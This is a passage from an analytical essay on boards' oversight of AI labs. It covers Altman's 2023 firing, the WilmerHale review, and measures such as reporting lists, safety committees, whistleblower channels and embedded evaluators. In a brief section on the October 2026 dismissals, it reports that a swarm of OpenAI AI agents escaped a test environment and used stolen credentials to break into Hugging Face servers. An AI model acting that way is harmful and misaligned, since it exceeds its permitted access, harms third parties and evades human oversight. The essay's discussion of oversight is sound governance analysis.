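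OpenAI's process looks vulnerable under these rules. According to an account Brockman posted the night of the firing, Sutskever texted Altman on Thursday evening asking to talk at noon on Friday. Altman, who was in Las Vegas for a Formula 1 race, joined a video call and found every director there except Brockman. Sutskever read a short statement firing him. Brockman, who chaired the board, learned in a separate call minutes later that he had lost his seat too.

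This does not sound like a regular meeting. If it was a special meeting, Brockman was entitled to notice as a director, and the text asking Altman to talk did not indicate that the board would vote on removing him. Since 1915, Delaware courts have refused to uphold decisions made at special meetings without proper notice to every director. The outcome of a challenge would have depended on OpenAI's bylaws and on whether the four had held an earlier, properly called meeting. Neither man sued, and the question had no practical importance after Altman returned.

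### The vote

Four of the six board votes were enough to remove Altman as chief executive, but removing him from the board was a separate step. In an ordinary corporation, shareholders remove directors, and Klaassen stayed on Allegro's board after losing his job. OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders, so the four directors needed authority under its governing documents to remove Altman and Brockman from the board.

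OpenAI made it harder to fire its chief executive in October 2025, when it adopted bylaws that require the votes of two-thirds of the for-profit company's nonemployee directors, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), which drew on an analysis by Schizer, Musk's expert witness. The 2023 decision would have met that standard, because all three nonemployee directors supported it.

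### What the statement of 17 November said

OpenAI (2023) announced that, after "a deliberative review process", the board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The board said this had hindered it in carrying out its responsibilities and that it no longer had confidence in him.

The board's wording closely follows the legal duty. It concerns what Altman told the directors and links his lack of candor to their work. Information is material to a board when it bears on that work. "Not consistently candid" covers omissions and half-truths as well as lies, so the phrase did not commit the directors to proving that he had lied.

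The statement gave no examples, subjects or dates. It did not accuse Altman of breaching a legal duty, but it did not rule out fraud or a safety emergency either. Its account of Brockman was a half-truth, because it said he would be "stepping down as chairman of the board" but not that the directors had removed him from the board. Readers could work that out only from the list of remaining members.

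The phrase "deliberative review process" also overstated what the board had done. O'Brien (2023) of the Associated Press reported the next day that OpenAI had pushed Altman out "after a review found" that he had not been candid. No formal investigation had taken place, but readers could easily have thought one had.

The board followed legal advice to keep its message short. Lawyers usually have several reasons for such caution. A specific accusation can bring a defamation suit, and some of the evidence against Altman was second-hand. Details could also have exposed Murati and Sutskever as sources, given investors grounds to sue, or put the confidentiality of legal advice at risk.

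The advice was better suited to a lawsuit than to a company whose staff could quit. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he "couldn't get anything out of anybody". Reid Hoffman, an OpenAI investor who sat on Microsoft's board, looked for embezzlement or sexual harassment and found neither. The directors could have said publicly that they were not alleging financial misconduct, and could have given Microsoft and OpenAI's senior executives a fuller account in confidence.

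### Five days in November

Murati, whom the board named interim chief executive, learned of the plan the night before the firing, and Microsoft only moments before. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way".

The employees had money at stake as well as loyalties. The investment firm Thrive was about to lead a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would have let many employees sell shares worth millions of dollars. Within hours of the firing, Thrive put the deal on hold and suggested it would go ahead only if Altman returned. Microsoft then offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him.

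More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. LegalTech News (2024) put the share at over 90 percent and noted that Murati was among them. Sutskever also signed. The letter showed that the board could not run the company without Altman, but it is poor evidence that he had been candid. Most of the signers could not have known what he had told the directors, and some signed after colleagues pleaded with them.

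The directors had no workable alternative. Sutskever testified that over the weekend they discussed a merger in which the rival lab Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, but that practical obstacles quickly ended the talks. He also recalled that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner answered that its destruction could be consistent with its mission. Her answer was defensible for a charity whose duty was to humanity rather than to its own survival, but it was unlikely to calm a staff in revolt.

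On 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary. The departing directors insisted on an outside investigation of the allegations.

Market Basket had a similar experience in 2014, when an earlier board fired Demoulas, citing his "failure to provide information to the Board". Employees walked out, customers boycotted the stores, and the company came close to bankruptcy before he returned. The directors who suspended him in 2025 expected the same reaction, so they hired lawyers and public relations firms in advance and suspended his main lieutenants with him. Laster called these preparations "prudent". Demoulas ran a publicity campaign, but this time the dismissal held.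 Shareholders with a majority of the votes also backed the directors, a form of support OpenAI's board could not have had.

### What WilmerHale found

A special committee of the new board hired WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the prior board, their advisers and OpenAI executives. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary with these findings:

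- A breakdown in trust between the prior board and Altman led to the firing.
- The 17 November statement accurately described the board's decision and its reasons.
- The directors thought that removing Altman would ease management problems, and did not expect it to destabilize the company.
- The decision did not stem from worries about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, how fast it was developing them, its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners.
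- The board acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond.
- The board acted within its "broad discretion" in dismissing Altman.
- Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

The finding about product safety is compatible with the allegations about GPT-4's safety approvals, because a director can think a model safe enough to release and still object to being misled about whether a panel has approved it.

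People often treat the summary as having cleared Altman, because they merge three separate questions.

| Question | Answer in the published summary |
|---|---|
| Did the board have the power to dismiss Altman? | Yes, it acted within its discretion |
| Did Altman breach his duty of candor? | No answer |
| Did his conduct require the board to remove him? | No |

The finding that the directors' statement was accurate comes closest to answering whether Altman was candid, but it establishes only that they gave their real reasons. They could have been sincere and still wrong about him. The finding that removal was not mandatory also leaves the question open, because boards often have a choice about how to respond to misconduct, and an officer can breach a duty without the directors having to fire him. The new board's "full confidence" in Altman was a judgment about who should lead the company.

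### Criticism of the review

WilmerHale delivered its findings orally and wrote no report. The summary is a few paragraphs long and does not discuss any individual allegation, so outsiders cannot tell which ones the firm examined or whom it believed. Toner and McCauley responded in March 2024 that they had told the investigators deception and resistance to oversight should be unacceptable.

Critics can also point to how OpenAI chose the people in charge of the review. During the talks over his return, Altman texted Nadella to propose a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with Taylor handling the investigation. McCauley testified that she had earlier worried about Taylor's deference to Altman. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence, but he was too far removed from the review to judge its integrity.

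Taylor, who chaired the new board, defended the outcome, saying that the directors had "unanimously concluded that Sam and Greg are the right leaders for OpenAI". According to OpenAI's summary, the committee gave WilmerHale the resources and authority it needed and received several briefings. Lawyers commonly defend oral reports by arguing that opponents in litigation may obtain written ones. OpenAI faced that risk, since Musk had first sued the company about a week before it announced the findings.

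This is a good reason not to publish a full report but a weaker reason not to write one, because attorney-client privilege can protect written advice too. Three new directors joined the board on the day OpenAI announced the findings, and they had no report to check for the firm's conclusions about, for example, the GPT-4 approvals. The lawyers could have put their factual findings in one document for all directors and their legal advice in another.

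### Why the Musk verdict did not settle the question

In *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* (April 2026), Musk's lawyers asked the court to remove Altman from the nonprofit's board and to remove both him and Brockman as officers of the for-profit company. They argued that courts commonly remove a charity's leaders for failing to protect its mission.

The jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. A claim can fail for lateness even if its allegations are true, so the verdict does not show whether Altman did what Musk alleged. Musk's case was about whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the jury did not have to decide whether Altman had breached a duty to the directors, though his candor with them was relevant to his credibility as a witness. For the same reason, an appeal that revived the case might not settle that question.

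A suit by OpenAI's nonprofit would raise the question directly, but it may also be too late now. Delaware courts generally apply a three-year limit to claims for breach of fiduciary duty, with exceptions for wrongs that stay hidden, and the prior board knew of the main allegations by November 2023.

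## How an AI lab can keep its board informed

A duty of candor deters an officer only if someone can notice a breach, and the directors of an AI lab are badly placed to do so. They cannot test an advanced model themselves, and the people who can test it usually report to the chief executive. In 2022 and 2023, OpenAI's directors learned of problems from an overheard dinner conversation, a remark in a hallway and one director's request for documents. A lab can leave less to chance by giving directors several channels of information that do not all pass through the same person. OpenAI and Anthropic now have some of these channels, though it is unclear how freely their employees can use them.

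### A reporting list and a register of interests

The easiest measure is a written list of what officers must report to the board, and how quickly. Whether an officer followed instructions is a simpler question than whether a fact was material. An AI lab's list might cover public releases, safety incidents, partners' tests of unreleased models, and any exemption from safety review. Such a list would have covered both Microsoft's test in India and the GPT-4 Turbo episode.

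A list of what officers must tell the board would have missed ChatGPT if it covered only models above some level of capability, because ChatGPT ran on technology close to what OpenAI already sold to developers. Officers may also come to treat anything not on the list as optional, so the list should state that the general duty of candor still applies.

A register of officers' outside interests would help with disputes like those over the Startup Fund and Helion. Each officer would list investments, board seats and positions of control, including unpaid ones, since Altman's answer about the fund was that he made no money from it. The work is mostly clerical but can be extensive, as Altman has estimated that he has invested in some 400 companies. Directors would first want to see the companies that do business with the lab.

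A dishonest officer can leave things out of a register, so someone outside the chief executive's office should check it against lists of the lab's suppliers, customers and investors. OpenAI strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and adopted new governance guidelines in March 2024, but its announcement gave no details of either.

### Safety decisions sent straight to directors

Toner discovered the discrepancy over GPT-4's approvals because she asked for the safety panel's documents. A panel that routinely sends directors its decisions, with dates, conditions and dissents, would expose a misreported approval without anyone having to ask. The drawbacks are that directors would have more to read and the panel would probably write more guardedly. Directors also can't learn about models the panel never saw from its decisions, so they need a separate list of planned releases and outside tests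 to check against those decisions.

OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that its members included Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Altman's membership made the committee a weak check on him as chief executive. He left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

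The committee gained firmer rights in October 2025, when OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, agreed not to oppose the change after OpenAI accepted conditions that included these:

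- The committee belongs to the nonprofit and can require safety measures, up to halting a model's release.
- Its chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. The chair can attend the company's board and committee meetings as an observer and receives the safety and security information that its directors receive.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
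- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board.

Because of the condition about the mission, an officer would struggle to argue that the company's directors did not need to know about a safety problem that had no effect on revenue.

As chair, Kolter has a right to the information the company's directors receive, so an officer who misleads them also misleads him. The safety panel's original records would be a better source, and the committee could request them as part of its oversight of OpenAI's safety processes.

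### Private meetings and the right to documents

Directors can also meet the heads of safety and legal without the chief executive. New York Stock Exchange rules already require something similar for company accounts, in that a listed company's audit committee must meet separately with management, internal auditors and outside auditors. A company's lawyer works for the company rather than its chief executive, and professional rules can require the lawyer to report serious wrongdoing to the board. Regular meetings make it easier to speak up because attending one does not imply an accusation.

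A head of safety may tell the board little if the chief executive alone sets their pay and can fire them. The board could require its approval for the hiring, pay and dismissal of the heads of safety and legal, though this would limit the chief executive's freedom to choose a team.

Relying on one head of safety also has risks. OpenAI said in August 2026 that its leads for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). A director who spoke only to Jain would depend on her for all three subjects. Turnover adds to the risk. The Next Web reported that OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, and that its safety head Johannes Heidecke later left.

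Section 220(d) of Delaware's general corporation law also lets a director inspect the corporation's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the director's position, and ask the Court of Chancery to enforce that right. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), Laster called the right "essentially unfettered" and held that a company generally cannot keep legal advice from a director, except in situations such as an open conflict between the two. A director can use the right without persuading a majority of the board, so it is valuable to someone who could not bring a derivative suit. It is much less useful when the director does not know what to ask for or the messages no longer exist.

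### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it thought this insufficient because the form makes directors accountable only to shareholders. It added a Long-Term Benefit Trust with five trustees. According to Anthropic, the trustees have no financial stake in the company, select some of its directors, and advise the board and management. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trust holds special Class T shares, which have a very small claim on the company's money.

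Officers owe their duty of candor to Anthropic's board, not to the trustees, so the trust needs its own information rights. Its shares entitle it to notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, also called for major decisions about models' capabilities and safeguards to be shared with both the board and the trust. The chief executive was one of the two people who made those decisions, so this information would come from management rather than an independent source.

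Directors the trust selects have the same right to documents as other directors. They are probably the trust's best source of information, if they are willing to question management and the company's confidentiality rules let them talk to the trustees.

### Whistleblower lines

Staff can use a whistleblower line to reach the board when every manager in between has a reason to keep quiet. OpenAI created an anonymous one for employees and contractors in March 2024. Three months later, current and former staff of AI companies published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat printed in full. They asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent expert body. OpenAI pointed to its "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

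Senator Schatz's office asked OpenAI in a letter whom its whistleblower channels report to. A channel that reports to the chief executive's staff is of little use for complaints about the chief executive. A California law that took effect in January 2026 partly addresses this problem by requiring the largest developers to give staff who handle catastrophic risks an anonymous channel. Developers must share the reports it receives with officers and directors at least quarterly, withholding each report from any officer or director it accuses.

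Anonymity has limits, since a complaint about a meeting that only four people attended will not stay anonymous for long. Some complaints will also be mistaken or malicious, and investigating them takes time and can damage innocent people. Directors should treat a complaint, like Sutskever's memo, as leads to check.

An employee who bypasses the reporting line and writes to directors may also be disciplined. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said the company's human resources department gave him an official warning for sending the board a memo about security, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI later fired him over an alleged leak and said his concerns were not the reason. Even if that is true, a warning for informing the board would discourage other employees from doing so. A lab can avoid this by stating in its policies that writing to a director is never misconduct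 in itself.

### The October 2026 dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of an incident it revealed in July. A swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

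OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It reportedly fired them after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages turned on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, 2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) described a suspicion that they had leaked model designs. The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company.

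Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. He said OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that Wang said the reason she was given was that she had accessed an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their fullest account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Wang had been given the access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and, when she opened a sensitive message, reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite".

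Neither account suggests that OpenAI fired anyone for telling the board something. The dispute is mainly about contact with outsiders, and a company can fairly dismiss a safety researcher who leaks its secrets. But while OpenAI called its policies clear, the researchers wrote that for the Hugging Face investigation "internal policies were being developed in real time". OpenAI's directors could check how clear the rules were by reviewing the policies in force on the day of each contact, the messages, what the researchers' managers had approved, and how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same.

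The researchers also mentioned rumors about a "shared board-level memo" and said that OpenAI had never raised it with them. An employee who hears such rumors may conclude that contact with directors is dangerous, whatever the real reason for the dismissals. The board could reassure staff by having independent directors review the dismissal of anyone in a senior safety role and giving that person a written reason and a chance to respond.

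Another episode raises more concern about whether the board was informed. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account comes from a letter that Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman on 29 October 2026. The letter cited the New York Times, and Constantin reported it. If the account is accurate, the employees could speak up, but it is unclear whether the executives passed the warning on. Under the agency rule and McDonald's, the executives should have either dealt with a credible warning of that kind themselves or reported it to the directors.

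### Evaluators inside the company

An outside evaluator with access to a lab's systems can check claims that directors cannot. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators*, on 15 October 2026, that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

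OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Altman had publicly promised this kind of access on 12 September. The dismissed researchers feared in their letter that OpenAI would use their firing to abandon it, but the November agreements suggest that it did not.

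The arrangement is most useful to a board if evaluators can send directors the unredacted report at the same time as management gets it. Otherwise officers may control which parts the directors see. In return, the lab gives up some secrecy and accepts a security risk. Evaluators can catch a false claim about how a model behaves or whether a safeguard works, but they are unlikely to notice an undisclosed investment or a false remark to one director about another. They also depend on employees who will talk to them, so Korbak's account of his dismissal is relevant even to labs with generous access agreements.

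### Following one claim through two labs

Suppose that at two AI labs, two weeks before a launch, the chief executive tells the head of engineering that the general counsel, the company's top lawyer, has cleared a new model to skip safety review. The general counsel has said only that no law requires a review. At the first lab, everyone reports to the chief executive, who alone reports to the board. At the second, the general counsel and the safety panel also report directly to the board.

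| | One reporting line | Three reporting lines |
|---|---|---|
| Safety panel | Asks why it has not seen the model; the chief executive cites counsel's clearance | Sends directors a list of planned releases, which shows no decision for this one |
| General counsel | Does not learn how the chief executive has used the advice | Tells directors in a private meeting what the advice actually was |
| Directors | Hear that the model is ready and assume it passed review | Ask the chief executive to explain before the launch |
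| Result | The model launches without review | The board orders a review or knowingly grants an exemption |

The second lab's directors can correct the mistake without first deciding whether the chief executive lied. They can then compare the explanation with counsel's written advice. A misunderstanding is plausible if the advice was one ambiguous sentence, but much less plausible if counsel had also written that company policy required a review.

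The second lab could still fail to inform its board. If the chief executive's office compiles the list of planned releases, it can leave the model off, so the panel should take the list from the engineers' release system. A general counsel who hopes to keep the job may also give directors a vague answer. Directors can make this harder by asking for the written advice.

### What better reporting cannot fix

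Officers owe the duty of candor to the board, not the public. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) argued that AI labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Casar and his colleagues complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter, dated 31 August, had left out the employees' warnings about monitoring. That omission could matter a great deal to Congress, but it would not breach the duty of candor if the directors knew about the warnings.

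A board may also know the facts and be unable to act on them, as OpenAI's directors found when the staff revolted in 2023. Anthropic's trust could face a similar problem. AI Lab Watch pointed out that the company's stockholders can apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic has not published enough to show that the trust could do anything the stockholders dislike. The people who helped design the trust reply that this takes a supermajority, and that the required share rises over time. A board's power to act therefore deserves as much attention as the information it receives. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has an advantage here because it can halt a release without replacing anyone.

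At OpenAI, overlapping boards weaken the nonprofit's oversight of the company. When the company restructured, nearly all the nonprofit's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. Most of the nonprofit's directors therefore learn whatever the company's directors learn, but they are unlikely to challenge a release as nonprofit directors if they approved it as company directors. The attorneys general required only two directors to be free of that conflict, too few to outvote the rest, though they can still ask difficult questions.

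### The case against more reporting

Critics can argue that these measures slow a company down and undermine its chief executive. Officers who have to document every decision take fewer risks, and a lab that pauses for its board may fall behind a less careful rival. Directors who receive hundreds of pages a month may miss important information. Private channels can also encourage executives who lose an argument to take it to the board, and a chief executive who expects this will confide in fewer people. Sutskever's secret memo, much of it second-hand, shows how badly a private channel can work.

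The worry about speed is strongest for ordinary product decisions, which is a reason to keep the list short. It is weak for exemptions from safety review, which should be rare and take minutes to report. The worry about undermining the chief executive is more serious, but a board can address much of it with fair procedures. Private meetings should follow a schedule that the chief executive knows about, and directors should normally ask the chief executive about any serious complaint before acting on it. If they fear that someone will destroy documents, they can secure them first.
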